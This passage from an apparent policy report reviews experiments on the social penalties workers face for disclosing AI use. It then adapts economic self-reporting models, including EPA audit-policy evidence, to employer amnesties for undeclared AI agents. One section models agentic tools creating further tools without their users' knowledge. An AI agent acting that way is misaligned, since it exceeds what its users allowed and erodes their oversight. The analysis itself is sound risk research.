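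The penalty was larger for women, whose average rating fell by 0.83 points. If the groups were about equal in size, men's ratings fell by about 0.4. Reviewers also rated women lower overall, at 6.21 against 6.77 for men. Acar and colleagues found a more severe penalty for older workers too. A rule requiring everyone to disclose AI use would therefore hurt some employees more than others.

In spring 2026, Atlassian asked 961 full-time American knowledge workers to evaluate an email that summarized a business proposal. Everyone read the same email from the same hypothetical colleague, but some also saw a short note saying that AI had helped. The notes varied in how much detail they gave and in the reason for using AI. Participants who saw a note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague to a senior leader for a high-visibility project.

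Atlassian also reports that evaluators rated the colleague who disclosed as ten times lazier. A ratio like this can come from small numbers, such as a rise from 2% to 20% in the share of evaluators calling someone lazy. The 24-point gap is a better measure of what an employee could lose by disclosing.

The colleague's stated reason for using AI made some difference. When the colleague said that AI "saved me time", 45% of participants rated the effort favorably and 43% would recommend the colleague. When the reason was supporting the team and the client, those figures rose to 56% and 51%. Both versions still scored much lower than the one that didn't mention AI. These results compare disclosure with silence, but an employee whose employer asks directly can't simply leave AI out of the answer.

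### How workers behave when others can see their AI use

The experiments so far measure how people judge a colleague who uses AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested whether workers expect to be penalized for using AI and change what they do to avoid it. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online job marketplace, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories for $10. After giving a first answer for each image, workers saw a recommendation from an AI model they knew was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it if it differed from their answer. About 30% of workers would get an offer to repeat the job at double pay, and their chances depended partly on a score from a human resources specialist.

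Almog varied what the specialist would see. For one group, the specialist would see only the worker's final accuracy. For a second group, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. For a third group, the specialist would see the same information as for the second, but Almog told the workers that he had assured the specialist of every candidate's strong record. All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to consider only how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI, so they had no official reason to avoid the AI's help.

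Workers still used the AI less when the specialist could see their use. Switching fell from 30.5% of cases to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but did not get more of them right. The assurance about their records made no difference.

A simple model explains the loss of accuracy. Suppose a worker thinks her own answer has a probability *p* of being right, and the AI's answer has a probability *κ*. To be as accurate as possible, she should switch whenever *p* is less than *κ*. If she expects the specialist to mark her down for switching, she will do it only when *p* is below a lower threshold, *τ*:

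*τ* = *κ* − *λ*

Here *λ* is the penalty she expects for relying on the AI, measured in accuracy. She turns down more good advice as this penalty grows. If *κ* is 0.85 and *λ* is 0.10, the threshold is 0.75, so a worker who is 80% sure of her answer will keep it even though the AI is more likely to be right.

Almog then had some of the rehired workers take the specialist's role and score other workers. A higher score gave a worker a better chance of becoming the scorer's partner, and scorers earned money for each correct answer their partner gave. On average, scorers deducted slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer. Workers who expected a penalty for using the advice had good reason to, because people like them imposed one even when doing so could reduce their own earnings.

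The workers seemed most afraid of looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose one strength to highlight in public feedback that future employers would see: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. When they thought the feedback would also show their reliance on AI, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. About 30% of the workers he asked wanted him to leave out the information about AI, and he did.

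This matters when an employer decides who can see the results of an audit. If line managers can see how much each person relies on AI, some staff will probably use even approved tools less, and their work may suffer. The workers in Almog's experiment could only use the AI less or accept that the specialist would see their use of it, but office workers can also move to a tool their manager can't see. Even under scrutiny, though, the workers in the experiment switched about 86% as often as they did in private.

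### Paying to punish AI users, and doubting those who deny it

People in an experiment may say unkind things about AI users because doing so is free. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) attached a monetary cost to disapproval. A first group of participants counted emojis in five picture grids, and some could press a button to see a correct answer from an AI model. Of those with the button, some knew that other people would see how many times they had pressed it. Others had to report their own use, and that report was the only record anyone would see.

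Then 491 British adults each got 40 tokens, worth a penny apiece, which they could keep or spend to reduce the bonus of someone in the first group. Each token spent destroyed five of the other person's 100 tokens. The spender gained nothing, and everyone they could punish had a perfect score. The table shows the average share of the bonus they destroyed.

| Tasks done with AI | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
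|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others observed the use | 9.7% | 13.7% | 18.1% | 24.6% | 29.6% | 35.8% |
| The person reported the use | 11.5% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 23.8% | 28.4% | 32.3% |

Participants destroyed nearly 10% of the bonus even for people who had no access to AI, so some of the punishment had nothing to do with AI. The rest of the punishment rose steadily with AI use. Full users lost 36% on average, but the median was 20%, because a minority of harsh punishers pulled the average up.

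People who reported using no AI lost slightly more than people who had been observed using none. Niszczota and Grützner attribute the gap to suspicion, since a claim of no use is convenient and anyone can make it. The gap was less than two percentage points and statistically significant in their main comparison, but people who reported no use did not lose significantly more than those who never had access to AI. The design may also have encouraged suspicion, because everyone in the self-report group had to make a statement and the punishers saw denials mixed in with admissions. Outside an experiment, most people who want to hide their AI use don't mention it.

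The gap reversed at high levels of use. People who reported using AI on all five tasks lost 3.5 points less than those others had observed doing so. Being honest about heavy use may therefore slightly reduce the penalty, which fits Schilke and Reimann's finding that being exposed is worse than disclosing.

That discount is far too small for honesty to be the better financial choice, however. A heavy user who admitted everything lost 32.3% of the bonus on average, while someone who claimed not to have used AI lost only 11.5%, whether or not the claim was true. If a heavy user who lies would lose 35.8% when caught, lying costs less on average unless the chance of being caught is above about 86%. People would probably punish an exposed liar more than someone who had merely used AI, which would lower that threshold, but the experiment did not include exposed liars.

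People can thus doubt a denial and still judge the person who made it fairly leniently. Suspicion alone gives heavy users little reason to be honest, and it also does some harm to honest non-users. An employer who asks staff whether they run undeclared agents would be in a similar position. An employee who truthfully says no can't prove it unless the employer can check. Some staff might therefore welcome a reliable audit because it would make their honest answers believable.

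### What compulsory disclosure does to managers and analysts

Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, studied a rule requiring everyone to disclose AI use in consulting firms, where analysts prepare legal, audit and advisory work for managers. In their survey experiment, managers rated work produced with ChatGPT as better than work produced without it, as long as they did not know about the tool. Disclosure removed this advantage, and managers also thought that the analyst had put in less effort.

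Yang and colleagues use agency theory, which concerns people who work for someone who can't observe everything they do. In those terms, a disclosure rule gives the manager information but puts the analyst at a disadvantage. Analysts who disclose that they used ChatGPT hand in a better document but don't get a better rating, and they seem to have worked less. If they don't disclose it, they get a higher rating unless someone finds out. The rule therefore gives analysts a reason to break it or to avoid a useful tool.

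*GPT in the Loop* (Yang, Allen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much the same team, found that disclosing the use of GPT improved managers' evaluation of the content. Managers at a leading consulting firm also could not tell which content GPT had helped to produce unless someone told them. The two papers' results conflict, so it is unclear whether disclosure lowers a document's rating. The finding that disclosure lowers estimates of effort is easier to believe because Atlassian found something similar, and a manager can think less of the writer even when pleased with the report.

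Managers in the 2024 study wanted analysts to disclose their use of the tool, but Yang and colleagues warned that managers and analysts might disagree about how junior staff should use it. A firm could encourage disclosure by rewarding the quality of the result instead of the apparent effort, because analysts who disclosed would then keep some of the benefit of using the tool.

### Whether the penalty fades when everyone uses AI

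The best evidence against a lasting penalty comes from a Microsoft study, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). In October and November 2025, 447 of the company's software engineers each reviewed four pieces of code and rated both the code and its author. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied the author's seniority and whether the commit message, a short note that accompanies a code change, included a disclosure that the author had used AI.

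The AI disclosure made no detectable difference to how engineers rated the code, the author's competence or the author's laziness, or to whether they would recommend the author for a job. For competence, *d* was −0.07, and the margin of error included zero but excluded a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company. The same engineers rated identical code lower when they believed a junior colleague had written it, so other labels could affect their ratings.

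Almost all of them (97.8%) used AI to generate code at least occasionally, and 81.2% used it to review code. They felt very comfortable disclosing this, averaging 6.17 on a seven-point scale for code generation.

The results from the Chinese company suggest that these two facts belong together. Only 41% of the reviewers there had adopted AI. Butler and colleagues report that the penalty was close to zero among those adopters (*d* = −0.02) and came almost entirely from the rest (*d* = −0.46). If those two figures also applied at Microsoft, where 97.8% use AI for code, the expected average would be:

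0.978 × (−0.02) + 0.022 × (−0.46) ≈ −0.03

That is close to what Butler and colleagues found. The calculation assumes that using AI changes how people judge others who use it. But people who already approved of AI may have adopted it first, in which case the remaining skeptics might keep their opinion even after they start using it. The Microsoft sample is some evidence against this, because nearly everyone in it uses AI, so it must include some reluctant users. However, engineers who dislike AI may be less likely to work at Microsoft.

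The result has other limitations. Some engineers may not have noticed the disclosure, which would hide a real penalty. Engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the AI label, compared with 7 of 236 on code without it, so some clearly read the label, but nobody asked the others whether they had. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, and four of the seven work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

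Schilke and Reimann's evidence suggests a more durable penalty. In their experiments, people who favored technology still reacted to disclosure, though slightly less strongly, and Reimann says the same was true of people who used AI frequently. Butler and colleagues read Schilke and Reimann's 2025 paper as a prediction that the penalty will persist as AI spreads. Writing for a general audience, Schilke and Reimann were less certain and said disclosure may eventually seem less suspect.

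The two teams may both be right, because they measured different things. Butler and colleagues asked about competence, laziness and code quality, but not about trust. An engineer can think a colleague who uses AI is capable and still check that colleague's work more carefully. The settings also differ. A frequent AI user who reads about an unfamiliar professor may still believe that people should do the grading, while the engineers at Microsoft were judging others for something they did themselves most days.

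Other experiments support the idea that using AI affects how harshly people judge AI users more than liking technology does. Niszczota and Grützner found that regular users of language models increased their punishment less steeply as another person's use rose, while enthusiasm for technology had no such effect. eWeek reported that in experiments at Duke University, people judged AI users less harshly when the tool seemed useful for the task or when a manager used AI.

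Atlassian found a similar pattern. Participants rated their team's attitude to AI on a scale from "prohibited" to "celebrated". Among those whose workplaces celebrated AI, the laziness penalty almost disappeared, and they rated the colleague who disclosed as more efficient than the one who said nothing. But Atlassian did not randomly assign people to workplaces, and it says these cultures are concentrated in technology-oriented industries and jobs, so the people in them may have been more favorable to AI from the start. The result also doesn't show that the gap in recommendations disappeared.

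The penalty for ordinary AI assistance probably shrinks once most of the people judging the work use AI for the same task. An employer shouldn't assume that this has happened across the company just because it has happened in engineering. A finance team whose members rarely use AI may think less of the first colleague who mentions using it.

### Admitting to a forbidden agent

In most of these experiments, someone tells a colleague, client or manager that AI helped with text or code. None of them tests what happens when employees tell an employer who can punish them that they used a forbidden agent.

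Disclosing unsanctioned agent use could harm an employee more than admitting only to getting help, because the employee also admits to breaking a rule. The harm could be smaller if the person told has no say in the employee's career. A security analyst who needs to know which accounts an agent can reach has little reason to ask whether its owner is hardworking. An employer could have staff report agents to the security team and keep the reports from those who decide on pay and promotion. The experiments make this look sensible, although none of them compared disclosure to these two audiences.

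People may also judge the use of agents differently from the use of writing tools. At Microsoft, the disclosure named a human author who had used AI as a tool and remained responsible for the code. Butler and colleagues contrast this with an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which engineers rejected code changes more often if they believed a machine had produced them on its own. Butler and colleagues also cite Schilke and Reimann's finding that people trusted an autonomous AI agent more than a person who disclosed using AI for the same task, because shared work made it harder to see who was responsible. Many workplace agents fall between these cases, because the employee who sets one up is responsible for it but may not have seen most of what it did.

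The amount of detail could also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reports an experiment in which newspaper readers' trust fell only when a notice described the use of AI in detail. A one-line notice did not reduce trust, though it did lead readers to check sources more. About two-thirds of the readers still said they preferred the detailed version. Employers may react differently from newspaper readers, but the result suggests a difficulty for agent registers, because a one-line statement that someone uses an agent leaves out its permissions and triggers. The security team needs those details, though a one-line statement may be enough for colleagues.

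Besides these social penalties, an employee would have to consider formal punishment and the chance of discovery. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) lists both among the factors that may influence disclosure, along with expected stigma and how often other people disclose. Fang and Lee note that even strict penalties for concealment may fail if writers think nobody will detect the AI. Researchers have mostly studied these factors one at a time, but an employee with a forbidden agent has to weigh them together.

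## Economic models of when people report themselves

In economic models of law enforcement, someone who has broken a rule compares the penalty for admitting it with the expected penalty for staying silent, which depends on the chance of discovery and the size of the punishment. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out the standard version in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They wrote mainly about public law enforcement, but thought the same reasoning would apply to an employer that treats staff who admit to drug use or petty theft better than those it catches.

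### Kaplow and Shavell's rule

Suppose first that nobody can report themselves. A person can do something that harms others and brings that person a benefit *b*. An authority examines people at random, each with probability *p*, and imposes a penalty *s* on anyone it finds to have done it. A person who cares only about average outcomes breaks the rule if the benefit is at least as large as the expected penalty:

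*b* ≥ *p* × *s*

The authority now offers a lower penalty, *r*, to anyone who reports themselves, and does not examine those who do. A violator reports if

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If the penalty *s* is 100 and the chance of detection *p* is 0.1, people who stay silent face an average penalty of 10, so they will report if reporting costs them 10 or less. This requires a discount of at least *s* × (1 − *p*), which is 90 here. The discount has to be larger when a violation is harder to detect.

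Kaplow and Shavell set the penalty for people who report themselves, *r*, equal to the probability of being caught, *p*, times the penalty for those who are caught, *s*. The average penalty for breaking the rule is then the same as before, so the same people break it, and all of them report. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to examine them. If 300 of a company's 1,000 employees have broken a rule and the company examines one person in ten, self-reporting reduces the number of examinations from 100 to 70, because only the 700 who didn't report are left to check. The company still has to carry out those 70, because violators report only if they risk being caught when they don't.

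Self-reporting also reduces risk. Most people would rather lose 10 for certain than take a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, and self-reporting gives them that option. In a 1991 working paper with the same title, Kaplow and Shavell showed that the authority can also benefit, because people who dislike risk will accept a penalty somewhat above 10 to avoid the gamble. The authority also needs to rely less on punishments that are expensive to carry out, such as prison or, for an employer, dismissing someone it would rather keep.

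These results assume that violators know what they have done and can judge the chance of detection, that the authority keeps its word, that *r* is the only downside of reporting, and that violators keep the benefit of the act whether or not they report it. Kaplow and Shavell also assume at first that examinations are always accurate, then show that self-reporting has an even greater advantage when they are not. If examinations miss some violations, the penalty for reporting has to fall to match the lower chance of detection. An audit that covers 40% of employees but recognizes only one agent in four gives each agent's owner a 0.1 chance of detection, not 0.4.

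How much self-reporting saves on examinations also depends on how the authority looks for violations. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a police officer watching a junction costs the same however many drivers announce in advance that they will turn illegally. Similarly, the cost of a program that scans every company laptop doesn't depend on how many employees report their agents. An employer that already runs one would save mostly on the follow-up work of finding out what each agent does and who depends on it.

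### The rule for an undeclared agent

The version below adapts Kaplow and Shavell's model to AI agents. It and its numbers are an illustration, not a published result. Unlike in their model, disclosure harms the employee's reputation, for the reasons the experiments on disclosure suggest, and the employee may lose the agent. In the original model, the benefit of the violation doesn't affect the decision to report, because a factory that dumped its waste last year has already saved the money. But most of an agent's value to its user lies in the future, so the employee loses that value if the employer takes the agent away.

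Let *v* be the agent's value to the employee, *k* the loss of reputation from disclosing it, and *m* the part of the agent's value that the employee loses by disclosing. An employee discloses if

*r* + *k* + *m* ≤ *p* × (*s* + *v*)

Suppose an agent is worth 30 to the employee who uses it, and disclosing it does 10 worth of damage to the employee's reputation. If the employer finds the agent, the employee loses it and suffers a penalty of 100, which includes any damage to reputation from being exposed. The chance of detection is 0.1. Without an amnesty, an employee who discloses loses 100 + 10 + 30 = 140. With an amnesty, the employee avoids the penalty but still loses 10 + 30 = 40 by disclosing, compared with an expected loss of 0.1 × 130 = 13 by staying silent. The employee therefore stays silent, even though the promise of no punishment is generous and sincere.

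| What the employer does | Cost of disclosure | Cost of silence | Employee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers an amnesty, with detection at 0.1 | 40 | 13 | Silence |
| Offers an amnesty and raises detection to 0.4 | 40 | 52 | Disclosure |
| Offers an amnesty and an approved version of the agent, with detection at 0.1 | 10 | 13 | Disclosure |
| Forgives everyone, including those it catches, with detection at 0.1 | 40 | 3 | Silence |
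| Forgives everyone and raises detection to 0.4 | 40 | 12 | Silence |

Either better detection or an approved version is enough to change the choice. Detection has to reach about 0.31 (40 divided by 130) before a plain amnesty works. If detection stays at 0.1, the penalty would have to rise to 370, which is more than the employer can threaten if 100 already stands for dismissal.

With the approved version, the employee gains only 3 by disclosing, so a replacement has to keep at least 27 of the agent's 30 units of value. A slower tool with fewer permissions, worth 20 to the employee, would raise the loss from disclosing to 20, and the employee would stay silent. But if detection rises to 0.2, the loss from silence is 26, and a replacement worth only 14 is enough. An employer that doesn't want to approve the agent as is can therefore make up for a weaker replacement with a moderately better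 audit.

The employer could also pay for disclosures. At a detection rate of 0.1, a reward of 27 would make up the difference between 40 and 13. But staff could then set up agents just to declare them, so a reward is safer if it covers only agents that existed before the employer announced it.

### Leniency has to depend on reporting

Forgiving everyone removes most of the reason to come forward, even though it seems kinder than forgiving only those who do. In the example, the employee's loss from staying silent falls from 13 to 3. More auditing can't make up for this. Even if the employer were certain to find the agent, she would lose 30 by staying silent and 40 by disclosing, because she loses the agent either way and keeps her reputation for longer by waiting. Conditional leniency works only if employees lose clearly more by getting caught than by coming forward.

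Employers may find it hard to maintain that difference between the penalties for staff who confess and staff who are caught. A security team that finds a harmless agent belonging to a well-meaning colleague will be tempted to let them off with a friendly warning. Other staff will hear about it and conclude that they risk little by staying silent. A modest penalty that managers actually apply, such as losing access to AI tools for three months, may therefore encourage more disclosure than a threat of dismissal that nobody believes. Kaplow and Shavell thought the difference was too small in many areas of law, where violators who confess get only a modest reduction in punishment even though they would otherwise have had a good chance of escaping it.

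Kaplow and Shavell also suggest basing the reduction in punishment on when a person confesses, with a large reduction while the police have little evidence and a small one when they have nearly solved the case. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) follows a similar principle in its 1995 Audit Policy, which reduces fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. To qualify, a company must disclose within 21 days of discovering the violation and before the agency announces an inspection (Stafford 2008, *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*). An employer could likewise close its amnesty before the first scan results arrive. If it accepts later disclosures on the same terms, employees can wait to see whether the scan found them.

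The EPA forgives only the punitive part of a fine. The company still has to pay back what it gained by breaking the rule. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, worked out when this is enough. Let *F* be the total fine and *x* the punitive share of it. A company that reports pays *F* × (1 − *x*), and one that stays silent expects to pay *p* × *F*. It reports if

*x* > 1 − *p*

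If the probability of detection is 0.1, the agency has to forgive more than 90% of the total to get people to report themselves. The employee in the example would lose 130 if her employer found her agent and 40 if she disclosed it under the amnesty. The amnesty spares her 90 of the 130, about 69%, which is too little, so she stays silent.

Leniency for those who report can bring benefits beyond the two that Kaplow and Shavell proved. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) summarizes two more that the economist Innes identified. Violators who report clean up the harm at once instead of only when caught, and people spend less effort avoiding detection. For an AI agent, cleaning up could mean cancelling an access key that is no longer needed. Less avoidance could mean that fewer staff move their agents to personal devices.

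### Who still stays silent

Most of the complications arise because a workplace may not meet the model's assumptions. For instance, employees differ in their chance of detection and may know it. In the example, an employee whose agent runs on a company laptop might face a chance of 0.4, while one who uses a personal account in a provider's cloud might face 0.02. The second employee expects to lose only 2.6 by staying silent, so she won't disclose even if the employer lets her keep the whole agent. The people who come forward will tend to be those whose agents a scan would have found anyway, so their declarations add less to what the scan finds.

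Employees can misjudge their chance of detection. If the true chance is 0.4 but they believe it is 0.1, they will behave as if it were 0.1. An employer with a good audit therefore has reason to publish how many agents it found, without naming anyone.

#### Promises that staff don't believe

The EPA's policy is a guideline for its officials, and Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues report the criticism that it contains no enforceable promise of a lower fine. Companies had reason to worry about being fined for what they disclosed. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never otherwise have known about.

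In the worked example, even slight doubt about the employer can deter disclosure. Suppose the employer promises no punishment and an approved version of the agent, but may break both promises. Disclosure costs the employee 10 if the employer keeps its word and 140 if it doesn't. Silence costs 13, so the employee has to be about 98% sure of the employer before disclosing. Few people trust their security department that much. If the probability of detection rises to 0.4, silence costs 52 and being about 68% sure is enough. A credible audit therefore also reduces the trust an amnesty needs, although a heavy-handed one could damage that trust.

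#### Amnesties that staff expect to happen again

An employee who expects another amnesty next year can keep the agent until then, or may even set up a new one, counting on being forgiven. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues describe a similar risk if the EPA waived fines for self-reported violations and also let companies keep the gains. A company that knew the agency checked its smokestack every December could switch off the scrubber each January, then report the violation in November and claim to have just discovered it. It would save the running costs for most of the year and pay no fine.

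Kaplow and Shavell's scheme avoids this problem, even though it is permanent, because people who report themselves still pay a penalty. Someone who plans to break the rule and confess expects to pay as much as someone who plans to break it and keep quiet. A permanent offer of complete forgiveness would let people break the rule and confess without penalty. An employer could combine the two approaches by offering full forgiveness once, for agents that existed before the announcement, and afterwards allowing a short period to declare each new agent, with a small penalty for lateness that grows over time. As a further safeguard, the EPA refuses the full discount if the same facility had the same or a closely related violation in the previous three years.

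#### People who don't know they broke a rule

Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that some people don't report because they don't know what they have done, such as a company that doesn't realize a chemical it uses is regulated. In the 1991 version they considered raising the penalty for false reports so that such people would check, but noted that this may not be worthwhile, because everyone who is unsure would have to spend time checking, while the authority would have examined only some of them.

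Pfaff and Sanchirico model a company that must pay for an investigation to learn whether it is causing harm. The investigation makes the regulator more likely to find out about any harm, because it leaves behind documents and informed employees. Ordinary fines then lead to too few investigations for two reasons. First, the company may discover a harm that is too expensive to fix, so that investigating only increases its chance of a fine. Second, it gains too little from fixing other harms, because a company that never investigates is less likely to get caught.

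An analyst who wonders whether her nightly script counts as an agent is in much the same position. Asking the security team would reveal the script to them, and writing down what it can access would create evidence. She can avoid both by not thinking about whether the script counts.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose lower fines for those who have investigated, even if they have neither fixed nor disclosed what they found. Regulators usually can't see who has investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on signs such as how a violation came to light. If the regulator found it through the company's own records, the company had probably been looking, and the fine should be lower. An employer could similarly be more lenient with someone whose agent it discovered from her own notes about the agent's permissions than with someone whose agent it discovered during an outage. An even simpler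 option would be to publish examples of what counts and let people ask about them anonymously.

#### What happens to people after they report

Disclosure may put an employee on a list of people to watch. In the example, a person who can keep an approved version gains only 3 by disclosing, so a loss of 5 in time and annoyance from extra monitoring is enough to keep her quiet. Environmental regulators seem to have reduced monitoring after disclosure instead. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that American hazardous waste facilities that reported themselves faced a much lower chance of inspection the following year.

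That reward can also be too generous. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might disclose its lesser harms to keep the regulator from investigating the serious ones. Similarly, an employee could declare a harmless agent that sorts her calendar and hope that nobody asks about the one with access to customer records.

Stafford's 2008 model shows how rewarding disclosure with fewer inspections can weaken compliance. The regulator puts facilities with good records in one group and those with bad records in a second, which it inspects more often. Facilities can commit deliberate violations, such as not treating their pollution, and accidental ones, such as an unnoticed leak, but they can get leniency only for reporting the accidental ones. In her illustrative case, the regulator inspects 5% of the first group and 25% of the second each period. A clean inspection gives a facility in the second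 group a 20% chance of returning to the first, while disclosing a leak gives it an 80% chance. More facilities then look for leaks, fix them and report them. But some that used to treat their pollution stop doing so, because they no longer fear being put in the second group now that they can easily leave it by disclosing a leak.

Facilities that could comply cheaply find and fix their leaks without telling the regulator, because an inspection doesn't worry them. Careful employees with safe, well-configured agents might also not report them. They have little to fear from an audit, so they have little reason to register their agents unless registration gives them something useful, such as technical support or a reliable connection to company data.

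In Kaplow and Shavell's model with several kinds of violation, the compromise is that people who report nothing have the highest chance of being examined, those who admit to a minor violation have a lower chance, and those who admit to the most serious violation have none. For an employer, this means that declaring a minor violation such as the calendar agent should reduce the chance of an audit only slightly. The authority also has to keep paying for the ability to examine people even if everyone reports, which Pfaff and Sanchirico compare to maintaining an army in peacetime.

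A successful self-reporting scheme may still leave a company with more agents than before. Rablen and Samuel show that self-reporting can reduce compliance but make society better off overall, because enforcement costs less. An employer whose staff run 120 agents and declare 100 is arguably safer than one whose staff run 80 and declare 20, but the policy will look like a failure to anyone who judges it by the number of agents.

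### When agents create more tools

All these models have a person who decides whether to report. Nobody makes that decision about a tool that an agent created without its user's knowledge. Canale and Soulis modeled how such tools could accumulate. Let *X* be the number of unapproved tools in a given month. The number in the next month is

*X*(next month) = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*) × *X* + *ρA*

Here *δ* is the share of tools that disappear each month because the organization finds and removes them or people stop using them. *A* is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, and each adds *ρ* new tools a month with its help. A fraction *φ* of the tools are agentic, and each of these creates *σ* more tools a month without anyone asking. If a fifth of the tools are agentic and each makes one new tool every two months, *σφ* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

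If *σφ* is smaller than *δ*, the stock eventually settles at a fixed level. If it is larger, the stock grows exponentially, because tools reproduce faster than the organization retires them. Canale and Soulis illustrate this with *ρ* at 0.5. When the organization retires 5% of tools a month, the stock grows without limit. When it retires 15%, the stock levels off once everyone uses an agent, at 10 tools per employee. Those figures imply that *σφ* is 0.10:

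0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10

In Canale and Soulis's model, a company of 1,000 people would have 10,000 unapproved tools even after tripling its rate of removal. This is ten times the level in their comparison case, where employees adopt tools but agents don't build them. They conclude that, besides removing tools, organizations need to slow their creation, for example by offering approved alternatives or limiting what agents may do.

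The model also suggests that a single amnesty might achieve little, because it reduces the stock once but leaves unchanged the rates at which tools are created and retired. With 5% retirement, existing tools multiply by 1.05 each month, so a stock cut in half would return to its old size in about 14 months, or sooner counting the tools that users keep adding. For a lasting effect, employees would have to keep declaring agents and everything those agents have built, and the employer would have to act on the declarations. Approving an agent takes it off the list of unapproved tools but doesn't stop it from making new ones.

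Nobody knows whether this growth is happening. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *σ*, the rate at which agentic tools create further tools without a person involved, and they chose their values to show the possible patterns. They don't claim that any organization is above the threshold. The exponential growth also follows from the form of the equation, which leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of tasks worth automating. An employer could start to estimate *σ* by sampling declared agents and counting the tools each one created in a month.

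## Records from regulation, tax, aviation and hospitals: amnesty and audit compared

Employers have only recently begun to offer leniency for undeclared AI agents, and few records yet show how staff responded. Environmental regulators, tax authorities, aviation agencies and hospitals have asked people to report themselves for decades. Their records let us compare what people volunteered with what was found through inspectors, banks or patient files.

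### Why companies report their own pollution

A good deal of this research is about the EPA's Audit Policy, which forgives the punitive part of a fine for companies that disclose their violations in time. Stafford explains that the whole punitive part is waived only if the company found the violation through an environmental audit or a similar regular check that no law required. The company must also usually correct the violation within 60 days, take steps to prevent a repeat and give the EPA any documents it asks for. A company that found the problem by chance can still have 75% of that part waived. The policy does not cover violations that caused serious harm.

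*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. The EPA regulated roughly 1.1 million facilities, so few disclosed. Stafford studied about 631,000 facilities subject to hazardous waste rules. In 2001, 325 of them (about 0.05%) disclosed a violation of some kind, while regulators detected violations at about 1%.

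Most violators probably did not disclose their violations. Regulators inspected only 3% of the facilities that year and found a violation at about a third of those. They tended to inspect facilities that were more likely to have violations, so the rate elsewhere was presumably lower. But even if only one facility in twenty had a violation, the 325 that disclosed would be about 1% of the violators.

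The companies that did come forward often had reason to expect an inspection. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) combined data on enforcement and on disclosures under the Audit Policy, and found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently been the target of one of several enforcement measures. The 2007 paper lists these as a recent inspection, an enforcement action, or a "compliance incentive program", in which the EPA singles out an industry, region or activity. In one such program, the EPA wrote to small steel mills and urged them to report their violations before inspections increased. An employer would be doing much the same if it opened an amnesty in March and told staff that it would scan their laptops in April.

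Stafford found that a typical hazardous waste facility had about a 0.02% chance of disclosing in 2001. The chance roughly doubled if regulators had inspected the facility at least once in the previous five years, or if the state had a law giving immunity from civil penalties to companies that disclosed. Disclosure was still rare in either case, at about 0.04%.

The evidence that immunity encourages disclosure is fairly good but not conclusive. *Coerced Confessions* also found this effect. But when Stafford looked only at the roughly 35,000 facilities that produced the most waste, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

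Some states instead offered audit privilege, which keeps a company's audit documents out of court. Stafford found no sign that this increased disclosure. She suggests that privilege makes it safer for a company to look for violations but gives it no reason to report them to the regulator. Similarly, if an employer promised not to use employees' own notes against them, staff might check their agents more carefully but still not declare them.

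By contrast, *Corporate self policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the Audit Policy. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that regulators had caught. Large companies used the policy more than small ones.

The choice of comparison group may explain this result. Regulators catch more violations at the companies they visit most, so the 551 caught companies had probably been inspected unusually often. Even if inspections encourage disclosure, the companies that disclosed might not have been inspected more often than this group. Toffel and Short describe a related study that also used caught companies for comparison but measured how often regulators inspected each industry and region. In that study, companies in heavily inspected industries and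 regions were more likely to disclose.

### Why most of what they reported was paperwork

The EPA regularly cited the number of disclosures as evidence that its policy worked. Pfaff and colleagues examined what the companies had disclosed. In one EPA newsletter, 511 of the 600 violations listed belonged to the telephone company GTE, which had failed to tell state agencies and local fire departments that it kept batteries filled with sulfuric acid at 229 sites.

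To find out whether GTE was typical, Pfaff and colleagues sorted the self-reported violations from 1994 to 1999 into the EPA's categories and compared them with the violations the agency had found itself. They used the proposed fine, before any discount for self-reporting, as a rough measure of a violation's seriousness.

| | Self-reported | Found by the EPA, handled in its own system | Found by the EPA, taken to federal court |
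|---|---|---|---|
| Share that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.7% | 3.7% |
| Average proposed fine | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |
| Average proposed fine under the main hazardous waste law | $468 | $20,537 | $740,725 |

Self-reported violations were also less serious than others of the same kind. For example, when companies failed to file required reports about toxic chemicals, the average proposed fine was $13,103 for those that reported themselves and $19,845 for those the EPA handled in its own system.

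The policy's rules explain part of the gap. They exclude violations that caused serious harm, so some of the worst could not have appeared among the disclosures. The discount is also worth most to companies with paperwork violations, because a company saves little by not filing a form, so almost all of its fine is punitive.

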